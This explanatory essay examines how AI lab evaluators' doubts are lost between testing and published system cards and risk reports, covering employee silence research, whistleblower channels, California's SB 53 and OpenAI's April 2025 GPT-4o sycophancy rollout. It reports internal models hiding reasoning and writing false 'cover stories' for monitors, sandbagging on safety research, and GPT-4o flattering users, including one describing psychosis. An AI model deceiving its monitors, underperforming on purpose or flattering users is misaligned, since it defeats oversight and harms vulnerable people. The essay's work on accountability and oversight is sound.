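# Why staff doubts fail to show up in published AI risk assessments

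## How a tester's doubt travels to a published risk assessment

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish assessments of the harm those models could do. Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. The assessment describes these tests and the lab's conclusions. Legislators, customers, journalists and researchers rely heavily on these documents because hardly anyone outside a lab sees the test records.

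An evaluator is someone inside or outside the lab who tests a model or judges its risks. Evaluators know a test's weaknesses better than any reader can. An evaluator may suspect that the test was too easy, think that the results support a weaker conclusion than the official one, or know that the team had four days for work that needed four weeks. Only some of these doubts reach the published assessment, and someone who reads only that assessment cannot tell whether evaluators had others.

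### The documents

The system card is the risk assessment most people see first. A lab publishes it with a model to describe the model's tests, known problems and safeguards. Many teams inside the lab contribute to it, and its readers are just as varied. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, lists possible readers of such disclosures, from affected communities and ordinary users to experts and regulators.

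A risk report is longer and contains more argument. In it, the lab says how much catastrophic risk its models pose and explains its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, runs to about a hundred pages and covers all of the company's models, including those only its staff use. It covers security controls and safeguards as well as what the models can do, and gives an overall rating for each of four categories of risk. Few non-specialists are likely to read it all.

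Both documents rest on a safety framework, a lab's standing rules for what safeguards each capability requires and who decides. Management adopts the rules, staff apply them, and outsiders read them as promises. Anthropic (2023) calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Such frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its two thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards ready before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and the company must also have safeguards during development.

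Doubts matter a great deal when a lab finds that a model has not reached a threshold (a "rule-out"), because the lab then doesn't have to apply the stronger safeguards. Ruling out a threshold is easy while models fail the relevant tests. Once they pass most of them, the tests no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it, and the lab has to rely on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", including a survey of its own staff. The wording of a threshold can also leave room for disagreement. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either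 the pace at which AI capabilities improve or only researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant the pace of improvement.

The remaining document is the regulator submission, a report or notice that a law or code requires a lab to send to a public body. Lawyers and compliance staff typically prepare it for officials, and the public may never see it. It need not match the risk report. Anthropic wrote that its risk report might meet some legal requirements but did not aim to meet them all. The company deals separately with laws such as California's SB 53, which define catastrophic risk in their own ways.

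### From the test to the page

A tester's findings usually go through a team summary, a draft report, internal review and a management decision before publication, though labs differ in the details. Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks testing whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. She ends up with scores, a pile of transcripts and a sense of how the model fails. Her team leader condenses all that into a page or two, which an editor merges with pages from a dozen other teams. Internal reviewers, who work at the lab but did not write the draft, send criticisms. Management then decides whether to release the model, and the lab publishes the final text alongside the release.

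The procedure OpenAI described in April 2025 fits this pattern. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, which can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision. The leaders therefore work from a recommendation based on two reports about a set of tests. They may ask to see more, but the procedure does not require it.

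Anthropic's risk report draws heavily on the system cards for its account of what the models can do, so a doubt left out of a system card gets into the risk report only if someone raises it another way. In February 2026 Anthropic published what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that staff had a different one. Two months later it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an external review of a risk report. An external reviewer is an outside body with access to a draft and its evidence, and can sometimes see things that ordinary readers can't.

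### Kinds of doubt

A tester who doubts the evidence is questioning the test itself. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested without these techniques may look weaker than it is. Rerunning the test with them largely resolves the doubt.

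A tester can doubt the conclusion even when the test itself is perfect. Two evaluators may accept every score and still disagree about whether the model could replace a junior researcher. The scores come from tidy tasks with clear answers, and the job does not consist of those, so running the same test again won't settle the disagreement.

Other doubts concern the process, such as too little time, too few people, or a reviewer who got the draft the night before. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance describes a round of evaluations, required every three months, that the team finished three days late, using the time to improve the tests. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Process doubts are awkward to write down because they don't point to a particular error. An evaluator who ran out of time can't name the problem she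 would have found. She may be able to use a channel Anthropic opened in 2026 for informal staff inquiries about possible breaches of its policy. That channel is less obviously useful to a colleague who thinks a conclusion is too strong, since a weak inference doesn't break any rule.

### What becomes of them

Some doubts are published intact. The rest are lost or weakened in one of four ways. The tester may never mention her doubt. She may mention it in a meeting or a chat message, but nobody adds it to the evaluation record. The doubt may be recorded internally but not published. Or the lab may publish a weaker version, replacing "this test probably misses the ability we care about" with "as with all evaluations, some limitations apply".

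*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed schemes for documenting AI systems and 22 empirical studies of their use. It finds that people in a hurry leave questions blank, copy text from documents about other systems, and forget what they did not write down at the time. It also warns that a public document may omit relevant details that an internal one contains. Much of the evidence comes from product teams and public collections of models, so it bears only indirectly on the labs with the most capable systems, where the documents are longer and more depends on each sentence.

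A recorded doubt may still change nothing. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a research review, found limited guidance on how uncertainty in audit or accountability records should affect deployment conditions.

The way a doubt is presented can also change at a later stage. Anthropic first recorded in an internal Capability Report that its testing had left out some techniques, then disclosed this in its public review of October 2024. By then it had added that it believed the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, but the review did not explain why.

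### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon called this pattern uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958), one of the founding books of organisation theory. Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The next person takes that inference as given, draws a further one from it and passes that on. The last person can hardly check the message and mostly has to trust whoever edited it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later devoted a chapter of *Organization and Decision* to uncertainty absorption.

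This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The sabotage section of Anthropic's 2026 risk report runs to about 45 pages and covers eight pathways to harm, from models quietly underperforming on safety research to models sabotaging decisions in major governments. The summary table reduces the section to "Very low but not negligible". Readers can find the reasoning in the full section, but that also consists largely of inferences, drawn from transcripts and internal records that the company keeps. The rating for novel chemical and biological weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", is the only one of the table's four that still includes the doubt.

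More mundane causes have the same result. Econlib's *bureaucratic information gathering*, an essay on expert advice inside large organisations, uses "information leakage" for what gets lost as each layer summarises for the next. Whoever summarises has little time and must choose what to include. Replacing jargon with plain words loses precision, and going back to the expert is difficult when several managers stand in between. Organisations accept these losses because the information that remains is still far more than one person could gather.

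### One in eight

Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up. Suppose a lab's evaluators hold 128 doubts about a new model, and half of the doubts that arrive at each of three stages survive it. The evaluators voice 64. Their colleagues record 32. The lab publishes 16, or one in eight:

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

Each stage let half through, so none looks like a cover-up. A fourth stage would reduce the share to one in sixteen. If a fraction *p* survives each of *n* stages, then *pⁿ* reaches the published assessment. The economist Gordon Tullock described a related problem with messages in bureaucracies, which he called "whispering down the lane". In the passage quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he says the amount of error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain.

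In practice, some doubts are probably more likely to be lost than others. "The score went from 40% to 70% when we gave the model more time" is easy to put in a summary, and a sceptical manager can check it. "Something about these transcripts bothers me" is hard to summarise and gives the manager nothing specific to check. Suppose instead that half of the 128 doubts come with a number, and that three-quarters of those survive each stage, compared with a quarter of the others.

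| | Doubts with a number | Doubts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Held by evaluators | 64 | 64 |
| Voiced | 48 | 16 |
| Recorded | 36 | 4 |
| Published | 27 | 1 |

The evaluators still voice half of their doubts. But the published page now has 27 measured doubts and one unmeasured one, although the evaluators began with equal numbers of each. Its total is 28 doubts, compared with 16 in the even-handed case, so readers would probably find it more candid.

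Nobody has measured how large this difference is in practice, but there are reasons to expect it. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, credits March and Simon with the point that organisations develop vocabularies that highlight some kinds of information and screen out others. A lab's vocabulary consists largely of thresholds and test scores. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangerous capabilities to prioritise, and one is that the risk be measurable. In 2025, deliberate underperformance by a model did not yet meet all five, and OpenAI put it on a list for further research. The measurability rule applies to categories of risk, not individual worries, but staff can learn from it what sort of thing counts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model after good test results, although some testers had felt that the model was slightly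 off.

### Why nobody can give a rate

Some doubts should be left out of a system card, because listing all 128 would make the few that matter hard to find. For example, the card doesn't need to mention an evaluator's suspicion that a model failed a task only because a tool was broken if a colleague has repaired the tool, repeated the test and got the same failure. *Fostering trustworthy information*, a paper on countering disinformation, describes both hiding and magnifying uncertainty as bad practice, and some uncertainties as mostly academic detail.

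Readers of a published assessment can't tell whether a doubt was answered or suppressed, because either way it doesn't appear in the text. NTIA complained that the differences between labs' disclosures made it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". Unlike a doubt cut from a draft, some omissions are disclosed. OpenAI said in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would not describe the model's size or training data, and the contents page of Anthropic's 2026 risk report lists a redacted appendix.

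Outsiders learn of lost doubts from post-mortems, reviewers who publish their disagreements, leaks, and people who quit. These sources give a skewed sample. Companies write post-mortems when something has gone wrong, so the doubts in them tend to be the ones that proved right. Reviewers see only what the lab lets them see. Leaked doubts are mostly newsworthy ones, and people who resign in public probably disagreed more than the colleagues who stayed. Such cases can establish that doubts get lost and how, but not how often, because that would require counting every doubt evaluators held, including those they never mentioned. A lab could count the doubts lost at the last stage by comparing its internal records with what it published, but it would still have to check whether each missing doubt had been answered.

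## Why staff keep doubts to themselves

Most research on why employees keep their doubts to themselves comes from workplaces other than AI labs, and much of it relies on asking people about times they kept quiet. Fear of punishment is only one of several reasons, and perhaps not the main one.

### Research on employee silence

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, each participant overheard that someone called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for news, which was described to some as very good and to others as very bad. When Lester walked in, 35 of the 36 participants told him he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% told him it was bad.

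The participants were not responsible for the news and had no reason to fear Lester. Almost all of them delivered the message, but when the news was bad, most left out the part that mattered. An evaluator who reports that testing is finished but doesn't mention that she distrusts the test is doing something similar.

Later experiments support different explanations for why people hesitate to give bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give people their test results. Participants took longer to give bad results than good ones only when they believed the test-taker could see them, which suggests they were protecting their image. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, found that participants were just as reluctant by text message or email as face to face, which better fits a private fear of upsetting the recipient. The motive matters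 because a lab's anonymous hotline would help an evaluator who worries about how she will look, but not one who doesn't want to embarrass the colleague who designed the test.

Bad news for a boss carries more risk than bad news for a stranger. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Most gave more than one reason for their silence:

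| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label | 30% |
| Organisation not open to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that it would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| Unsupportive boss | 20% |

More people mentioned becoming known as a complainer or a troublemaker than losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues suggest that this label can harm an employee even if no manager punishes her. Coworkers stop including her in discussions and cooperate less, her work suffers, and the label begins to look deserved.

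A man at a non-profit said he and his colleagues usually didn't tell project directors about gaps in the research. Interviewees who could speak up about only some things could mostly discuss a particular task, but not wider problems in the organisation. An evaluator in that position would report a bug in a test, but not her view that the tests as a whole can't support the conclusion.

The study's list of reasons for staying silent is more useful than its 85% figure, which is weak evidence about AI labs. The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study of speaking up, with a raffle as the incentive. A single episode of silence was enough to count someone in the 85%.

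Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed in 2000 that silence spreads through an organisation as employees tell each other what happened to people who spoke up, and come to share a belief that doing so is dangerous or pointless. The later interviews fit this. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same problem and were keeping quiet too. *Sounds of Silence*, an article from New York University's business school, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. When everyone waits for someone else to object, a manager may reasonably conclude that the team agrees.

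Whether staff voice doubts also depends on whose job it is to object. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility and found that people with unclear roles distorted more of what they told their supervisors, while people who trusted their supervisors distorted less. An evaluator's job at a lab plainly includes running tests, but it may not include disputing what management concludes from them.

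Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a weighing of expected costs and benefits. In a crude version, an evaluator speaks up if

*p* × *b* > *q* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that speaking changes the finding, *b* is how much that matters to her, *q* is the chance that it damages her career, and *c* is how bad the damage would be. Say that *b* is 100 and *c* is 80. With a 5% chance of changing the finding and a 10% chance of damage, she compares 5 with 8 and keeps quiet. If a new policy halves the chance of damage, she compares 5 with 4 and speaks. But if she thinks the chance of changing anything is only 1%, she compares 1 with 4, and the same policy makes no difference. Protection from retaliation does nothing about futility. The formula also leaves out emotion, as Milliken and colleagues point out: frightened people more easily recall examples that confirm their fear, and so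 probably overestimate *q*.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI once had departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise a former employer. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites a post on the forum LessWrong saying that these terms bound more than 500 former employees for life, under threat of losing vested equity, which they had already earned. The number is second-hand, but the threat meant that even people who no longer had a boss to worry about had a large financial reason to say nothing.

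OpenAI's non-disparagement terms became public in May 2024. According to AIWI, OpenAI then dropped them from future contracts and released former employees from them, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to ban non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, create a verifiably anonymous route to boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public after trying internal processes, according to the Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. OpenAI replied that it already had question-and-answer sessions with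 the board, office hours with leaders, and an anonymous hotline. The staff also asked for a culture that embraces open criticism, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. This request would do the most to help an evaluator who merely disagrees and has no wrongdoing to report.

OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that such agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that a company spokesperson had said its whistleblower policy protected those disclosures.

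OpenAI staff can now criticise the company more freely, but confidentiality still limits what they can say. When OpenAI presented its *Raising Concerns Policy*, it wrote that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A tester's doubts about an unreleased model rest largely on scores, transcripts and details of the model's behaviour, which a company could well regard as secret. She may therefore be able to tell the public that she is worried but not explain why.

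Some people who spoke out still work in the industry. AIWI notes that Neel Nanda, who signed the 2024 letter, still runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed it after leaving OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. These cases are evidence against an industry-wide blacklist of critics, but they may not reassure a junior evaluator, who has less of a reputation to fall back on. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no publicly known whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since its previous assessment that summer, but this could mean either that staff had no complaints or that they kept them to themselves.

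### What staff told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, is the most direct account so far of doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. They said that in internal tests the models had become difficult or perhaps impossible to contain or control, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

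Staff had voiced these doubts and were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives did not grasp how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If they believed that arguing further internally was futile, talking to a reporter made sense as another way to influence the decision.

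Two dozen sources can't show what most staff at two large companies think. Some were outside the companies, and employees who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than those who don't. Still, with that many sources, the article is unlikely to reflect only one or two disgruntled people. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already covered a government-commissioned report that described significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. But that question was about the whole industry, and someone can want a slowdown while agreeing with every finding in their own employer's risk report.

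An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that staff hold these doubts.

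The companies' leaders were also expressing alarm in public. Altman had called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". But these warnings were about the pace of the whole field and didn't commit either company to any finding about its own models, whereas the sources were talking about particular models that their employers had already built.

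A finding of that kind belongs in a system card or a risk report. A model that stays internal usually has no system card in which a doubt about releasing it could appear, but Anthropic's risk report covers such models too. The 2026 report's rating for sabotage risk, "very low but not negligible", seems very different from what the sources told Axios. The rating may predate the models they were worried about, in which case both could be right. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains rules on the scope and timing of risk reports. Timing matters because a report can be accurate on the day Anthropic publishes it and out of date by the time staff test the next model.

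### What a reporting channel can carry

An employee who raises doubts in ordinary meetings without result may use a formal reporting channel, if she knows how it works. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public whistleblowing policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were private and the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic published a partial policy that December.

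The test case is an evaluator who accepts every score behind a rule-out but thinks the scores don't justify that conclusion. Her colleagues ran all the required tests and wrote what they believed. Depending on where she works, she could try Anthropic's policy on noncompliance, OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, or the whistleblower section of SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models.

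| | Anthropic's noncompliance policy | OpenAI's route for safety concerns | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee for breaches of the law |
| Who receives the report | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Compliance team | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
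| What counts | A suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |

**Anthropic.** According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an evaluator who disagrees with a risk report can file a complaint anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. It goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if the complaint is about that officer. The officer then needs to know which part of the policy the company has broken, and she can't name one. She could allege that the risk report is knowingly misleading, but she doesn't believe that. She must either drop the point or accuse her colleagues of something worse than she thinks they did, which could earn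 her a reputation as a troublemaker. The officer can still act on a well-argued disagreement, but the policy wasn't designed to make that happen. Anthropic's policies on other kinds of misconduct don't help her either, because an honest disagreement isn't misconduct.

The evaluator is better off under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), because it separates "AI Safety Concerns" from misconduct. Its examples include emerging risks from new capabilities and gaps in testing or launch processes, so she doesn't have to claim that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI prefers that she first raise the concern in ordinary discussions. If that fails, she can go to Compliance or use the anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance consults people who know the subject and may pass her concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. It may also take no further action if it concludes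 that the right people have already considered the concern.

Compliance checks whether the right decision makers had enough information, not whether they reached the right conclusion. If the Safety Advisory Group has read the evaluator's objection and rejected it, the process has worked as OpenAI intends. The company tells staff that when a decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a sensible rule for running a company, since somebody has to decide. But the policy doesn't require anyone to mention the disagreement in the system card, so readers may not learn of a doubt even if it went through every step of the process.

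OpenAI also handles the two kinds of report differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, after an investigator has gathered documents and interviewed people. For a safety concern, it promises to say when the review has finished but sets no deadline. It also says the review is "not considered a formal investigation". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nonetheless calls the policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies.

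Anonymity may not protect the evaluator much at either company. If only four people ran a test, a detailed objection to it narrows the possible authors to those four, while a vaguer one gives the reviewer less information. OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle kinds such as deliberately isolating someone, but doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. No policy can easily stop colleagues from privately deciding that someone is difficult to work with.

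SB 53 gives an evaluator more protection, but on narrower terms. The section that FindLaw reproduces bars companies from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This probably covers an in-house evaluator of dangerous capabilities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law leaves out contractors and testing firms, so an outside evaluator probably doesn't qualify. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the final text for omitting many job roles.

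Her doubt then has to be about a large enough risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. "I think we are too confident that this model can't do a junior researcher's job" doesn't meet that definition by itself. She would have to argue that the model probably can do the job, that this makes some disaster more likely, and that the danger is specific and substantial. Each of these claims is a judgement, and she has a doubt because the evidence is unclear.

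Alternatively, she could report a breach of the law. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and LawAI notes that employees can now report such statements to the authorities. This part of the law comes closest to protecting someone who doubts a published finding. It would help an evaluator who knew that her lab had hidden a failed test, but it would be much less useful to one whose colleagues sincerely drew a stronger conclusion than she would have.

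Even the alarming behaviour in the Axios article might not count as a critical safety incident under the law. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, a model's deception of its developer counts only when it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Much of what the sources described happened in internal tests.

SB 53 gives covered employees at large companies an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The company must update her every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. But LawAI noted that protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, not just good faith. An evaluator with an honest but thinly supported doubt could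 therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this section of the law if her employer punished her.

If she does have a claim, she only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She can seek damages and a court order. The state penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

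SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists. OpenAI's policy likewise notes that EU law may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The employees who spoke to Axios therefore probably had less legal protection than if they had gone to the attorney general, but they reached far more of the people who read system cards.

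## Hunches without a test result behind them

An evaluator may have only an impression to report. For example, after she has spent two days talking to a model, something about it may bother her even though it has passed every test. The best-documented case involves flattery in ChatGPT rather than catastrophic risk. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of it a week after the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

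By early 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check on such updates. In offline evaluations, staff score the model's answers to prepared questions. In "vibe checks", people who design the model's behaviour chat with it and judge whether it feels right. Safety evaluations test whether the model meets a safety standard. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new version, and the company looks at their ratings and how they use it.

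A blocking evaluation can stop a launch if the result is bad. Other results only inform the decision. OpenAI used the word "blocking" only for its safety evaluations, which dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It also had tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them more to track progress.

| Check | Described as blocking? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
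| Offline evaluations | No | Generally good |
| Vibe checks | No | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | No | Users liked it |

The safety result comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day, which had become an important measure of success for the product team.

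None of the checks OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to release it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists who authorised the release as an open question. The update had no system card because OpenAI wrote those only for big launches, and the company later admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

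The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. In a more worrying case that Georgetown Law cites, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

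The previous version flattered people too. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and OpenAI had gone back to one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was withdrawn from ChatGPT in February 2026.

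### Why the test results won

OpenAI concluded that the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. This can easily happen when a release process consists of pass marks. A low score stops the launch without anyone having to argue for it. But an impression has no score, so someone has to make an exception for it and then defend the delay to colleagues who have a page of good results.

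Those results deserved less weight than they got. The offline evaluations didn't cover sycophancy, so passing them was no evidence against it. The favorable A/B tests may even have been evidence of sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 updates flatter users too much, and that 8 of those 10 win their A/B tests, compared with 45 of the other 90. Then 8 of the 53 winners flatter too much, which is about 15%, up from 10% of all updates. These numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible for HH in particular. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so the A/B tests partly measured the same approval that the model had been trained to get.

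The testers' wording may also have made their concerns easier to dismiss and pointed people to the wrong problem. OpenAI says some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. A complaint about tone sounds like a matter of taste, and a manager can reasonably prefer the users' taste. A complaint about sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it.

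Some staff apparently did use the word "sycophancy". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated the user too much. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, though the company also says it had been discussing the risk for a while. Both accounts could be true if testers discussed sycophancy in the channel but gave vaguer feedback on the update.

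### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over issues such as deception, hallucination and personality. It said it would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

Later system cards mostly show OpenAI turning worries into measurements. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the most recent GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader scored the test, the model had in effect been trained to do well on it.

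The GPT-5 card also mentions emotional dependency, which OpenAI called "particularly challenging to measure". That autumn the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT handles distress and created new evaluation sets. By the time it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added emotional reliance and mental health to the safety evaluations it runs before every deployment.

A company can still overrule a concern that has a test result behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. Online testing showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. As in April 2025, the company went ahead on the more reassuring evidence, but this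 time readers could see the conflict. The card's safety section doesn't include a separate sycophancy score, so readers can't track that score from GPT-5 onwards.

OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that could block wide use of Astra by staff, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These evaluations check for bad conduct by the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections, after it began to suspect that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It later confirmed this with a mixture of benchmarks and expert assessments. Expert judgement therefore counted, but the experts had concrete results to support it, including a working attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

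OpenAI has acted on weaker evidence when its rules made that easy. In August 2025 it treated one of the GPT-5 models as "High" risk in biology while admitting it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. This led to extra safeguards, a much smaller step than cancelling a launch. Testers' impressions might have more influence if they too could trigger something modest, such as another week of testing or a smaller rollout.

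If OpenAI has ever held back an update because of impressions alone, outsiders probably wouldn't learn about it from a system card.

### Testing in days

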